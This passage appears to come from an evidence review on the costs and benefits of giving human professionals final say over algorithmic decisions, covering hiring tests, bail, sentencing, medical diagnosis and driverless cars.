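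Hoffman and colleagues checked whether the managers might have had good reasons for their overrides. If managers were accepting shorter stays to get more productive workers, output per hour should have been higher, but there was no sign of this in the six firms with data. If the green applicants in a pool happened to be weak, those passed over should have done badly when they were hired later. Instead, yellow and green applicants who had been passed over for a red one stayed roughly 12% to 14% longer than the red applicant did. Greens passed over for a yellow stayed 4% longer, which could be chance.

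This wasn't an experiment. The records also don't show job offers, so some apparent exceptions may be cases where green applicants turned down an offer. None of the firms hired strictly by the test, so these data can't be used to calculate how much giving managers the final say affected results. Managers who made more exceptions got worse results, but a few of those exceptions may have been good ones. Managers may also have more useful private information about applicants for skilled jobs or jobs in teams.

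### People who disbelieved a lie detector

Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025), in *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, gave 373 people ten written statements each, about events such as surgery or a car accident. Half the statements contained lies. A slider beside each statement showed whether an AI judged it true or false, and how confidently. No AI was actually used; the researchers set the judgments so that 89% were correct for one group and 54% for the other.

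In the first group, participants' ratings had an AUC of 0.76, compared with 0.90 for the AI's, so giving participants the final say lowered the AUC by 0.14. With the poor AI, participants scored 0.57 and the AI 0.54, a difference that could be due to chance.

Participants especially resisted accusations. When the AI called a statement a lie, they moved its rating an average of 19 points towards the truthful end of a 100-point scale. When it called a statement true, they moved the rating only 5 points the other way. They also departed further from more confident accusations. Loconte and colleagues think people resist accusations partly because they assume honesty by default and find it unpleasant to accuse somebody. But anyone who half ignored the AI and rated most statements as fairly truthful would produce the same pattern, so it's unclear whether the confidence itself put people off. The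 researchers had set the confidence at random, so a very confident verdict was no more likely to be right than a hesitant one.

### Why people override badly

Some overrides are nearly random, which lowers accuracy whenever the algorithm is usually right. The New York bail study is still the best evidence that this inconsistency matters in practice. A model that reproduced the judges' general habits without their case-to-case variation did better than the judges. In the older dataset that Riedl and Weidmann analysed, participants on some tasks also varied nearly as much in how readily they deferred to the AI as in how good their own judgment was. The outcome of a case would then depend partly on who made the final decision.

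Vivid cases can distort decisions about other people. After seeing a defendant charged with homicide, the low-skill judges in the mid-Atlantic city became harsher on unrelated defendants, but the high-skill judges hardly reacted. Experiments in which volunteers sort photographs provide little evidence about how common this effect is elsewhere, because nothing shocking happens in them.

The *JAMA* paper emphasises algorithm aversion as the cause, but this is hard to isolate. People who reject good advice may distrust machines, or they may prefer their own opinion to anybody's. Telling these apart requires giving some participants the same advice from a person. The lie-detection experiment had no such group, and its results look at least partly like overconfidence. Earlier research has found that laypeople detect lies no better than chance, and participants knew that the better AI was 89% accurate.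 Yet on average they rated their own performance slightly above the AI's, and those who rated themselves highest departed furthest from its verdicts. Aversion also isn't universal, since the clinicians who examined ear images accepted most of the recommendations that contradicted them.

Even people who don't dislike algorithms have to know which decisions to override, and this may be the most basic difficulty. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani et al., 2026) compared GPT-5-mini with over 420 people on questions that tested knowledge, factual accuracy, the reading of long documents and the detection of deception. On the 952 questions in the main test, the model scored 68.9%, and the majority answer among the people who saw each question was right 49.9% of the time. People were right and the model wrong on only 8.9% of questions, so someone who always knew which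 to believe would have scored about 78%. A procedure that chose between them by comparing their confidence scored 69.3%, achieving less than a twentieth of the possible gain.

The researchers also showed people the model's two most likely answers, with reasons, for the questions on which it was least confident. People's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the model's 37.7%. Almost all of the gain came from questions the model had got right, where people improved by 17 points by accepting its suggestions. On questions it had got wrong, they improved by 5 points, which could be chance.

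*Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), an experiment on how people revise their beliefs after AI advice, suggests that they stay close to their first opinion, more so when they feel sure of it, and respond differently to advice that agrees with them than to advice that doesn't. The radiologists who read chest X-rays with an AI likewise gave its evidence too little weight.

### Loss of skill

People who rely on an algorithm may also lose the skill they need to correct it. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes the main evidence, a Polish study of colonoscopy. In the three months before their clinics introduced AI, 19 experienced doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of examinations. In the three months afterwards, the rate was 22.4% in the examinations they still did without AI. The study didn't assign anyone at random, so a change in the patients or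 the season could explain some of the fall.

A Norwegian trial found no such loss. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of examinations in the first phase and 27.2% in the last. The rate for the seven inexperienced doctors rose from 31.9% to 36.3%, but nearly all of that difference disappeared once the researchers adjusted for which doctors had done the examinations. The AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they were using it, but afterwards they performed about as well as they had before.

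A loss of 3 or 4 points would be consistent with both results. The Norwegian estimate for experienced doctors is imprecise enough to allow a fall of up to about 5 points, and the Polish estimate allows a fall as small as 1.6. Training with AI might even help beginners. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025), a retrospective study of six doctors, found that those who had trained with AI later did better colonoscopies than those who had trained without it. All three studies concern what doctors find when the AI is off. They didn't measure whether doctors become worse at noticing the AI's mistakes while it is on, which matters more for deciding who should have the final say.

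### What researchers have tried

Explaining the AI's answers or showing how confident it was made no significant difference in the 106 experiments, although many researchers had hoped that either would help people override more wisely. In the later collection on generative AI, explanations were associated with a larger improvement over people working alone, but Vaccaro and colleagues caution that experiments with explanations may differ in other ways. This improvement also doesn't show that explanations help people reject bad advice.

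In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024), AI support raised participants' accuracy from 31% to 56% on average, but lowered it from 29% to 14% when the AI's suggestion was poor. Some participants saw an explanation contrasting the AI's choice with the one a person would likely make. They over-relied on the AI almost equally whether they saw this explanation immediately or only after making a decision.

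A confidence score can help only if it tends to be lower when the AI is wrong. In the study by Xu and colleagues, GPT-5-mini was similarly confident in its right and wrong answers, which is why choosing by confidence gained so little. The warnings in the hotel review experiment worked better, but the researchers had planted the AI's mistakes, so they knew where to put the warnings.

Giving people feedback on their decisions looks more promising. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the 74 papers that reported the 106 experiments and found only 10 in which participants were told whether their decisions turned out right. The typical experiment was a single session of about 30 cases with no practice. Participants therefore had little chance to learn how good the AI was, or how good they were themselves.

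| Experiments | g, compared with the better of the two alone | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| With feedback | 0.12 | −0.28 to 0.34 |
| Without feedback | −0.17 | −0.37 to 0.00 |
| With feedback and explanations | 0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |
| With explanations but no feedback | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |

The estimates are very uncertain. Only the last interval excludes zero, and the third row is based on just 24 effect sizes. The estimated advantage of feedback was 0.34, with an interval that just includes zero. It was larger, at 0.60, among experiments with explanations, while feedback made no clear difference among those without them. This makes sense if feedback lets people learn whether an AI that gives good explanations also gives correct answers. But none of the experiments varied feedback while keeping everything else the same, and those that gave feedback may have used easier or more learnable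 tasks.

Newer evidence comes closer to a direct test. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) describes two experiments with the same materials and procedure, in which students talked to an assistant that was helpful, unhelpful or mixed. In the first, students received feedback after each conversation and learned to rely on the assistant according to how helpful it had been. In the second, they received no feedback, and their reliance didn't change however bad the advice had been. This shows that feedback changes how much people trust an AI assistant, but not that people who get feedback do better with the AI than the AI does alone.

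In the three studies where Berger and colleagues could follow participants from case to case, people who had useful signals to learn from gradually came to agree more with an AI that was better than they were. This learning makes overrides rarer, which brings the accuracy lost by giving people the final say towards zero. To do better than the AI alone, people would also have to learn which overrides are worth keeping. Many professionals get too little feedback to learn either of these things. A bail judge never finds out what a jailed defendant would have done if released, and a radiologist who clears a patient may hear about a missed cancer years later or not at all.

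Another approach is to give the person and the AI separate parts of the work. Only 3 of the 106 experiments fixed this division in advance, and their average gain of 0.22 could easily be due to chance. In the later collection, dividing the work was associated with better results relative to the better of the two working alone. Xu and colleagues had GPT-5-mini break difficult questions into steps and pass the steps where its confidence was low to people. This raised people's accuracy by 25 points on questions about long texts and by 10 on factual searches, but did not raise it on detecting deception. They suspect that the model divided up the content of a conversation in a way that left out whether anyone was being deceptive.

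An employer or a court could also limit how far, or how often, people depart from the algorithm, though there is little evidence on how well this works. In a 2021 lie-detection study by Kleinberg and Verschuere, which Loconte and colleagues describe, an algorithm alone was right 69% of the time. Accuracy fell to about chance when people could overrule it, and also when they could only adjust its score within set bounds. Limiting the number of overrides might work better in hiring, where the managers who made the most exceptions got the worst results. Hoffman and colleagues suggest that firms consider such limits, but warn that they could demoralise managers and would also bind the few who have useful information that the test doesn't capture. The same rule would be harder to justify for the bail judges, because the best and worst of them overrode the algorithm equally often.

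## From accuracy gaps to welfare costs

A loss of 4 percentage points in accuracy can do little harm or a great deal, depending on the decision. If a manager overrides a hiring test and picks a worse applicant, the firm loses some weeks of training. A patient whose doctor overrides a correct diagnosis may be unharmed, or may lose years of life. To measure the harm, we have to identify which decisions change, trace what then happens to people, and put a value on those outcomes.

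Suppose an AI recommends treatment for 1,000 patients, and doctors' overrides add 40 wrong decisions. Many wrong decisions do no lasting harm, because the patient would have recovered anyway or somebody corrects the treatment later. If one in ten does harm, and each harm shortens a life by three months on average, the overrides cost one year of life in total. American studies of medical spending often value a year of life at $150,000, which makes the final say cost $150 per patient:

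0.04 wrong decisions × 0.025 years of life lost per wrong decision × $150,000 = $150

Because these factors multiply, the cost is zero if any of them is zero. An algorithm may rank patients by risk much better than doctors do and still change no decisions, if both put the same patients above the cut-off for treatment. Or it may change many decisions, but only for patients who would do equally well with or without treatment.

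### Accurate advice that changed little

In the MARS-ED trial at a Dutch university hospital, doctors saw a machine-learning score of how their emergency patients were likely to fare. The score was accurate, with an AUC of 0.84, but treatment plans changed for only 1 of 644 patients, ReachMD reports. The doctors saw the score after making a preliminary plan, so they may have ignored useful information. Or they may have already known that a patient was in danger and learned nothing from the score about what to do differently. In that case, taking the final say away from them would have gained nothing.

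Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Kenya, has an AI system that checks clinicians' notes during a visit and shows a red alert when it detects a probable serious mistake. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025), a study of 39,849 visits, found that clinicians with the system made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. In the randomized trial that followed, clinicians with the system wrote better plans, but this did not significantly reduce treatment failures. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, assigned 103 clinicians to work with or without the system and analysed the results for 9,347 patients. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had the AI and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were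 23% lower with the AI, but the uncertainty interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher.

The trial doesn't rule out a useful benefit, but there was little room for one, since treatment succeeded for about 98 patients in 100 without any AI. Clinicians also didn't act on much of the AI's advice. Experts who reviewed 1,000 red alerts judged 92% of them at least mostly safe and appropriate, but clinicians followed only 195 in full, 573 in part and 232 not at all. The experts thought the clinician's response was unjustified in 716 cases. Following more of the alerts would have changed more treatments, though nobody knows how many failures that would have prevented.

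Ranji uses this trial in a reply to the *JAMA* essay *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?* For decades, hospitals have tried to improve care by identifying processes associated with good outcomes, such as following a guideline, and measuring how often staff carry them out. Some of these measures track patients' health, but others became widespread despite weak evidence, and many leave out things patients care about, including trust and unintended harm. Ranji thinks the evaluation of medical AI may repeat these mistakes.

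In a trial consistent with this warning, AI support for diagnosing heart attacks in emergency departments led doctors to use more evidence-based care but did not improve cardiovascular outcomes, according to Medical Xpress' *Using AI to support heart attack diagnosis in emergency department* (2024).

Ranji's objection is a good reason not to convert a lead in diagnostic accuracy directly into lives saved, but it doesn't particularly favour doctors. If better diagnoses make little difference to a group of patients, then a doctor who overrides the AI does them little harm or good, whether the diagnoses get worse or better. The choice of method for those patients would then depend mostly on expense and on what the patients prefer.

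### The cost of judges' final say in New York

In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Algorithms*, Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2024) evaluate several algorithms using the marginal value of public funds. This is the benefit to the people a policy affects, in money terms, divided by the policy's net cost to the government (spending minus savings). If a $10 million programme saves the government $6 million and people value its effects at $8 million, the measure is 8/4, or 2. When a policy that benefits people saves the government more than it costs, economists call the value infinite.

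Their main example is bail in New York City. They assume that judges can still set bail in 20,000 arraignments a year and that they detain half of those defendants, or 10,000. In the simulation by Kleinberg and colleagues, an algorithm that decided alone could detain about 40% fewer people without increasing missed court dates or crime, which would mean 4,000 fewer detentions. But the economists expect judges to see the algorithm's advice and make the final decision, and they assume that judges would achieve a quarter of that reduction, or 1,000 fewer detentions.

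The average stay in the Rikers Island jail is 115 days, and a day costs the city about $1,500 per person. Most of that is for staff and buildings that the city still pays for when one prisoner leaves, so the economists count only 20% as a saving, which comes to $34,500 per detention. They estimate the benefit to the defendant at $3,200, made up of $2,200 for freedom and $1,000 for higher earnings afterwards. News reports put the cost of building the city's actual bail tool at $2.7 million, which they round up to $4 million to allow for officials' time. The value of the algorithm is then

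(benefit to the public + $3.2 million) / ($4 million − $34.5 million)

The denominator is negative, so the value is infinite, provided the public doesn't lose from the change.

The same figures give a rough cost for letting judges have the final say, although the economists don't calculate one. If judges avoid 1,000 detentions a year and the algorithm alone would avoid 4,000, the judges' final say leads to 3,000 additional detentions. Each costs the public $34,500 and the defendant $3,200, for a total of about $113 million a year, or $5,700 per arraignment. Someone who values a judge's decision for its own sake would be asking others to pay that amount. Banning the tool would cost about $151 million compared with letting the algorithm decide. The marginal value of public funds doesn't capture these differences because it is infinite whether the algorithm or the judge decides.

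This last step is an illustration, and its one-quarter figure is assumed, not measured. Ludwig and colleagues meant the figure to be conservative about the tool's benefits, but a low figure for what judges achieve also makes the loss from giving them the final say look large.

| Share of the possible reduction that judges achieve | Detentions judges avoid | Further detentions the algorithm would avoid | Yearly cost of the final say |
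|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 4,000 | $151 million |
| One-tenth | 400 | 3,600 | $136 million |
| One-quarter | 1,000 | 3,000 | $113 million |
| One-half | 2,000 | 2,000 | $75 million |
| Three-quarters | 3,000 | 1,000 | $38 million |

Results from other states span almost the whole range in the table. Ludwig and colleagues cite Albright's finding that an algorithm's recommendations raised release rates in Kentucky by 15 percentage points. The same rise in New York would mean 3,000 fewer detentions, as in the bottom row. But they also cite research showing that Kentucky's judges later drifted back towards their old habits, and that a tool in Virginia had no detectable effect on how many people judges jailed, as in the top row.

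New York's own records don't show how much of the possible reduction judges achieved. Goh, Rempel and Weill (2025), in *Alignment with New York City’s Pretrial Release Assessment*, found that judges set bail or ordered detention in 41% of the violent felony cases in which the tool had recommended unconditional release. If that reflects a quarter of the possible reduction in those cases, judges would have set bail or ordered detention in about 55% of them without the tool. Nobody knows whether they would have, and the researchers couldn't even tell how often judges had considered the recommendation.

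The other inputs matter as much. When the number of prisoners on Rikers Island fell steeply, the number of staff hardly changed, so the city may save much less than 20% of the average cost. At 5%, the quarter assumption gives $35 million a year instead of $113 million. The value placed on freedom, however, could make the estimate too low. The figure of about $19 a day ($2,200 for 115 days) comes from research on what defendants would pay to avoid jail, and many defendants are too poor to pay much. If a day of freedom were worth $200, the final say would cost about $175 million.

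All these sums also assume, based on a simulation, that crime and missed court dates wouldn't rise. If judges know things about defendants that aren't in the data, some of the 3,000 people are more dangerous than they look. The gain from releasing them would disappear if one in ten committed an additional crime that did $377,000 of harm. A deployed algorithm might also become less accurate as policing and the population change. A small town would have fewer cases over which to spread the cost of building one. At $34,500 saved per avoided detention, a $4 million tool has to avoid about 116 detentions to pay for itself.

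Ludwig directs the research centre that helped New York build its tool, which is a reason to check the assumptions carefully. But the paper calls only for more research on such algorithms and more trials of them, and does not recommend that governments start using them widely. I would also treat the $113 million as a rough figure, too imprecise for its second digit to be meaningful. Giving judges the final say could plausibly cost New York tens of millions of dollars a year.

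### Testing for heart attacks

Medicine has a common unit for outcomes, the life-year, which is one more year of life for one person. Economists can divide the cost of a test or treatment by the life-years it gains and compare the result with what a year of life is worth.

Every year hundreds of thousands of Americans go to an emergency room with chest pain. Doctors must decide whether to order a stress test, which costs about $4,000, or a catheterization, in which a specialist threads a thin tube into the heart's arteries, for about $28,000. Sendhil Mullainathan and Ziad Obermeyer trained an algorithm to predict which patients had a blocked artery. *Overuse and Underuse of Health Care* (Baicker and Obermeyer, 2022) reports that about two-thirds of the tests went to patients whose risk was predictably low, and some of those tests cost as much as $1 million per life-year gained. Doctors also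 left some predictably high-risk patients untested, some of whom later had heart attacks or died. Testing those patients would cost about $46,000 per life-year gained, so the money spent to gain one life-year through the least useful tests could instead gain about 22.

The researchers had some evidence that the additional tests would save lives. Some emergency-room shifts test more patients than others, and patients arrive on a given shift largely by chance. On average, patients did no better on the shifts that tested more, but among the few whom the algorithm rated high-risk, deaths within a year were 34% lower on those shifts. This finding answers much of Ranji's objection because it connects the algorithm's predictions to survival and not just to a correct diagnosis. The researchers estimated that the best policy would cancel 62.4% of current tests and add new ones equal to 15.6% of the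 current number.

Ludwig and colleagues consider a smaller cut in testing. They estimate that Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, could pay for 34.7% fewer tests with no loss of welfare and save about $4.8 billion a year. If doctors with the final say cancelled only a quarter of those tests, Medicare would still pay $3.6 billion a year for the rest. This second figure relies on the assumption used for bail, which is no better supported here. It also overstates the contribution of the algorithm's accuracy, because part of the saving comes from requiring a larger health benefit before ordering a test, which a hospital could ask its doctors to do without an algorithm.

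Doctors also have information that the algorithm lacks. Baicker and Obermeyer mention a bruise on a high-risk patient's chest that explains the pain, and blood results that aren't available for everyone. They therefore don't recommend testing every high-risk patient. When they wrote, a randomized trial of the algorithm was under way.

Life-years can also be used to weigh a missed diagnosis against a needless test. Suppose a missed heart attack shortens a patient's life by five years, and a stress test would have saved all five. If a year of life is valued at $150,000, the miss is as bad as about 190 needless stress tests, leaving aside any follow-up. A doctor is then right to override the algorithm and order a test whenever the patient's chance of a heart attack is above roughly 0.5%, even though nearly 200 such tests may find nothing for each one that finds a heart attack.

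### Crashes per mile

Driving doesn't require converting accuracy gaps into harm, because crashes are both the errors and the harm, and researchers can count them per mile. They compare the algorithm alone with people alone, so the result gives the cost of a law that requires a human driver.

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's taxis had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in several American cities. They were in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. If people had driven those miles, there would have been about 841 more injury crashes, including 55 more that killed or seriously hurt somebody. Waymo's cars had 82% fewer injury crashes and 95% fewer crashes that killed or seriously hurt somebody, so their average injury crash was also less severe.

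Waymo publishes the comparison itself, but the data come from crash reports that federal law requires, and outsiders can repeat the calculation. The human crash rate is adjusted upward for the roughly 32% of injury crashes never reported to the police. Without that adjustment, Waymo's rate would still be about 74% lower than the human rate. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports a separate analysis by the insurer-funded Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), covering about 50 million miles driven from 2021 to 2024. The IIHS found 81% fewer injury crashes and 68% fewer crashes of the kind people normally report. The difference varied by city, from 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix to 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small.

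Some of the advantage may come from where and how the cars drive. Half of Waymo's crashes happened on streets with speed limits under 25 miles per hour, compared with 8% for human drivers, and nearly half its miles were without passengers, so fewer people were in the cars to be hurt, according to TechSpot. Waymo adjusts for the parts of each city its cars use, but not for the time of day, and its main cities get little snow. The human average also includes drivers who are drunk or half asleep. That average is the right comparison if a law would put average drivers back on the road, but many of Waymo's passengers would otherwise take a taxi, and Waymo knows of no public data on how often taxi drivers crash.

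None of this measures the effect of having a person in the car who can take over. IIHS warns that supervising an automated car is monotonous, so attention fades, and that many drivers trust the technology too much. Of the 89 Waymo crashes in its data that were serious enough to count, 25 happened with a person supervising. But IIHS gives no mileage for supervised trips, so we can't tell whether the supervisor made them safer.

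### Who gains and who loses

In the bail calculation, about 92% of the money goes to the government and 8% to the defendants. Adding the two treats a dollar in the city's budget as equal to a dollar for someone who has just spent four months in jail. The defendants who would go free are disproportionately poor. New York's jail inmates are 57% Black and 32% Hispanic.

A net reduction of 4,000 detentions would also leave some people worse off. Kleinberg and colleagues found that judges released nearly half of the defendants whose predicted chance of failure was as high as four in five. An algorithm that ranked defendants by risk would detain many of these people. If it detained 2,000 people whom judges now release, it would have to release 6,000 whom judges now detain to reach the net reduction of 4,000. Those 2,000 people would be detained because of a prediction, and some of them would have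 come back to court if released.

Judges' overrides also affect racial groups unevenly. In the violent felony cases where New York's tool recommended release, judges set bail or ordered detention for 44% of Black defendants, 39% of Hispanic defendants and 29% of white defendants. The tool recommended release at nearly the same rate for all three groups. The gap in setting bail between Black and white defendants shrinks from 15 percentage points to 6 after allowing for differences such as criminal record and housing. But the tool's score already includes those facts, so Goh, Rempel and Weill argue that judges give them too much weight, and that this widens the racial gap. The average therefore doesn't show that part of the harm from letting New York judges override the tool falls on Black defendants.

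Many of the people who benefit from driverless cars never chose to use one. Waymo's figures include 87 fewer crashes that injured a pedestrian and 56 fewer that injured a cyclist. The roughly 180 injury crashes that did happen may have hurt people whom a human driver would not have hit. This matters to a government only if it looks beyond the total and considers causing a new injury worse than failing to prevent one. Even then, the difference would have to be very large to outweigh the 841 crashes avoided.

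### Professionals' time

Requiring a professional to decide also takes the professional's time, even if it doesn't reduce accuracy. AI that only advises may not save any of that time. In the Kenyan trial, the median consultation lasted 11 minutes with or without the AI. The AI cost 4 cents per patient.

Sometimes the extra time is worthwhile. In the Swedish study of 55,581 mammograms, adding one radiologist to the AI led to 15 more cancer diagnoses. If a reading costs $10, the figure Agarwal and colleagues used for American chest X-rays, the radiologist costs about $556,000, or $37,000 for each additional cancer found. At $150,000 per life-year, that is worth it if finding the cancer now adds at least three months to the woman's life on average. The true threshold is higher, because this calculation leaves out the cost of recalling healthy women and the harm of treating cancers that would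 never have caused trouble. Still, the radiologist could plausibly be worth paying for.

The answer is different where there aren't enough professionals. Sub-Saharan Africa has about 0.3 physicians per 1,000 people, less than a tenth of the average for rich countries. A clinician who spends one minute approving each of 110 automated decisions loses the time for ten consultations of the usual length in the Kenyan clinics. *The Relative Value of Prediction in Algorithmic Decision Making* (2023) compares the benefit of predicting more accurately who needs help with the benefit of helping more people, and derives when each is larger. If a clinic can see only a tenth of the people who need it, seeing more of them may do more good than choosing slightly better among them. Where professionals are this scarce, a mandate could do most of its harm by leaving more patients unseen, which measures of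 accuracy don't count.

### Rare, large failures

The calculations so far assume that the algorithm works as it did in testing. Ludwig and colleagues acknowledge that badly designed algorithms can have "disastrous" results, and say they consider only those that are carefully built and aimed at the right goal. Their estimates therefore leave out the failures that most worry people who want humans to have the final say. These failures could be widespread. Ludwig and colleagues note that algorithms are cheap because the same software can run in every courtroom without losing quality, but this means that an error in the software would also affect every courtroom.

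The bail figures can be used to estimate how large an algorithm's failure would have to be to justify giving judges the final say as a safeguard. Suppose an algorithm that decides alone breaks down once in ten years, and judges with the final say would prevent half of the resulting wrongful detentions. Under the quarter assumption, those judges detain 3,000 more people a year than necessary, or 30,000 over the decade. The breakdown would therefore have to jail 60,000 people wrongly, as many as are arraigned in three years. The threshold would change if the breakdown did a worse kind of harm, such as freeing people who go on to kill, or if judges made better use of the tool. If they achieved three-quarters of the possible reduction, it would fall to 20,000 people, still a full year of arraignments.

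For driverless cars the margin is much smaller. Waymo's cars have avoided about 55 serious crashes so far, so a single faulty update that caused 55 across the fleet would cancel that gain. No such failure appears in the figures to date, but 271 million miles provide little evidence about one that might happen once in a billion miles. IIHS thinks the federal reporting system isn't good enough to monitor a large expansion, because companies must report their crashes but not the miles they drive. Waymo publishes its mileage voluntarily but its competitors don't, so outsiders can't tell whether the competitors' crash rates are rising.

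## Whether the evidence carries over to decisions about values

Everybody wants fewer car crashes, so legislators can judge driverless cars mostly by how often they crash. People disagree much more about what a criminal sentence should achieve. A sentence may protect the public, punish the offender or give them a chance to reform, and one that does the first well may do the others badly. Such decisions are value-laden: they depend on which aims should count and how much, as well as on what will happen. Most of the evidence that algorithms do better than professionals comes from tasks with a single agreed aim, so it may not apply to value-laden ones.

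### The two parts of a sentence

Sawyer (2018), in *Breaking open the “black box”*, asks readers to imagine sentencing a 19-year-old woman whose friends talked her into stealing a car. Her youth is a reason for a harsher sentence, because it makes another crime more likely. It is also a reason for a milder one, because she is less to blame when her brain is still developing and friends have more influence at her age.

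Suppose a judge can sentence a car thief to a year in jail or to probation. The decision requires a prediction of how much a year in jail would lower the thief's chance of committing another felony in the next three years, and a valuation of how large that reduction must be to justify jail. Say an accurate algorithm predicts a reduction of 15 percentage points. The judge would jail up to ten 40-year-olds for a year to prevent one felony, but only up to five teenagers, because teenagers are less to blame and have more to lose. The reduction must then be at least 10 points for a 40-year-old and at least 20 for a teenager. With the same forecast of 15 points, the judge would jail a 40-year-old and put a 19-year-old on probation.

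A better forecast can help this judge. If the judge guesses a reduction of 15 points when the true figure is 25, the judge will give probation to somebody who should go to jail by the judge's own standard. But even a perfect forecast can't show whether five teenagers is the right number, rather than two or ten.

### Aims that the algorithm leaves out

An algorithm whose designers used the ten-to-one rate for everybody might recommend jail for 100 teenagers like the car thief, and the judge might override it every time. If the teenagers then commit 15 more felonies than they would have if jailed, a researcher who counts felonies records a loss. The judge considers sparing 100 teenagers a year in jail to be worth 20 felonies, so by the judge's weights the overrides did as much good as preventing 5. The designers' rate makes it worth only 10, which means the overrides did as much harm as 5 extra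 felonies. Whether the judge's final say does good or harm here therefore depends on how a teenager's year in jail is weighed against a felony, and court records don't contain that weight.

The judge's leniency is an omitted payoff, like the dental school's wish for graduates who will work in towns without a dentist. Kleinberg and colleagues considered this problem in their study of bail, since judges might care especially about violent crime or racial inequity. In their simulation, the algorithm reduced racial disparities and every category of crime, including violent crime, so neither aim explains why the judges did worse. Ludwig and Mullainathan, who both worked on the bail study, still warn in *Fragile Algorithms and Fallible Decision-Makers* (2021) that the outcomes algorithms predict often represent judges' goals poorly.

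An appeal to omitted payoffs could excuse any mistake, because a judge can always claim to have had another goal. The claim is more credible if the law allows that goal and the judge's decisions are consistent with it. A judge who spares some teenagers while jailing others who are younger, safer and no more to blame can't be acting out of concern for the young. Researchers can detect that inconsistency without knowing how much weight the judge gives to age.

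### Leniency and bias in Virginia

*Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) provides the best evidence on what judges are doing when they depart from a risk score. In the early 2000s, Virginia began giving judges a risk score for people convicted of nonviolent felonies. If the score was below a cut-off, the sentencing guidelines recommended an alternative to jail or prison. Judges could ignore this recommendation, and did so more than half the time. One Virginia judge, explaining why, likened using the score to going to a psychic.

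The scores had some influence. People just below the cut-off were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison than people just above it. But the share of nonviolent offenders whom judges locked up stayed the same, and Stevenson and Doleac found no reliable fall in reoffending. To find out why, they looked at which defendants judges kept out of jail among those with the same risk score and guideline sentence.

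Defendants under 23 were 6 to 7 percentage points more likely to get an alternative than older ones. The gap appeared both among people with low scores, 44% of whom got an alternative, and among people with high scores, 16% of whom did. Judges were also more lenient to women and to people without a job. The departures were unrelated to a second risk score built from court records, so there was no sign that judges were correcting the official score's forecasts. This doesn't rule out that judges had useful private information, because the second score also left out what they saw and heard in court.

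Stevenson and Doleac then simulated what would have happened if judges had followed the tool completely. Relative to older defendants, those under 23 would have become 15 percentage points more likely to be locked up, and their sentences would have become about 45% longer. Under the judges' actual decisions, the increases were 4 points and 12%. The judges' discretion therefore protected young people, but according to the version published in 2024, it also led to more incarceration overall than strict adherence would have.

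Leniency towards the young plausibly reflects judges' values. Every American state has a separate justice system for children, and several treat offenders in their early twenties more gently in adult court, so judges can defend the practice openly. However, a judge who wrongly believed that young people were less dangerous would have made the same decisions. Stevenson and Doleac think this explanation is unlikely, given the long tradition of leniency. To know for certain, researchers would have to ask judges for their forecasts separately from their sentences.

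Race is different, because no lawful aim calls for harsher treatment of Black defendants. Among people with high scores, judges were about 3 percentage points less likely to show leniency to a Black defendant than to a white one with a similar score and guideline sentence. Stevenson and Doleac found no significant gap among people with low scores, but Yi-Jen Ho's later study of over 50,000 Virginia convictions did. According to Tulane University's *AI sentencing cut jail time for low-risk offenders*, Black offenders were 6% less likely to get probation than similar white offenders, and their jail terms averaged a month longer. Bias is the more natural explanation, though unrecorded differences between the cases could explain part of this.

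The leniency towards women is harder to classify. Judges may want to avoid separating mothers from their children, or they may find women more sympathetic. Nobody has checked whether judges are most lenient to women with children at home, and about as lenient to fathers raising children alone, as they should be if the first explanation is right.

Taking away the judges' discretion wouldn't necessarily have helped Black defendants, since the tool gave them higher scores on average. In the main simulation, full compliance raised their chance of being locked up by 3.7 percentage points relative to white defendants, though this result disappeared under another definition of compliance.

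Ho also reports that, among people for whom the tool recommended an alternative to jail, 14% reoffended when the judge accepted the recommendation and 26% when the judge jailed them anyway. Ho concludes that following the tool reduces reoffending. But the same figures would appear if judges had correctly identified the more dangerous people and jailed them, so a raw comparison can't separate the two explanations.

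Stevenson and Doleac suspect that judges are also reluctant to jail young people before trial, even though they are mostly supposed to consider only risk at that stage under the law. If so, some of the judges' apparent errors in the bail studies were deliberate. But this can't explain the whole gap, because the New York model that imitated judges' general habits would have copied any general leniency towards the young, and it still did better than the judges.

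### Forecasts inside value-laden decisions

One argument that the evidence carries over is that a judge who weighs desert and mercy also has to predict who will reoffend, and researchers can score that prediction separately. Ludwig and Mullainathan describe a study by Gottfredson, who had judges in Essex County, New Jersey, write down their forecasts for 960 defendants in 1977 and 1978. Twenty years later, the correlation between the forecasts and what the defendants had done was only about 0.2. Omitted payoffs, meaning goals the judges had besides preventing reoffending, can't explain this result, because Gottfredson scored the judges' forecasts and not their sentences.

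A formula might not have done much better. A correlation of 0.2 means the forecasts accounted for about 4% of the variation in reoffending. In Virginia, Stevenson and Doleac's own machine-learning model explained less than 3%. The defendants and follow-up periods were too different for a direct comparison, but both results suggest reoffending is hard for anybody to predict.

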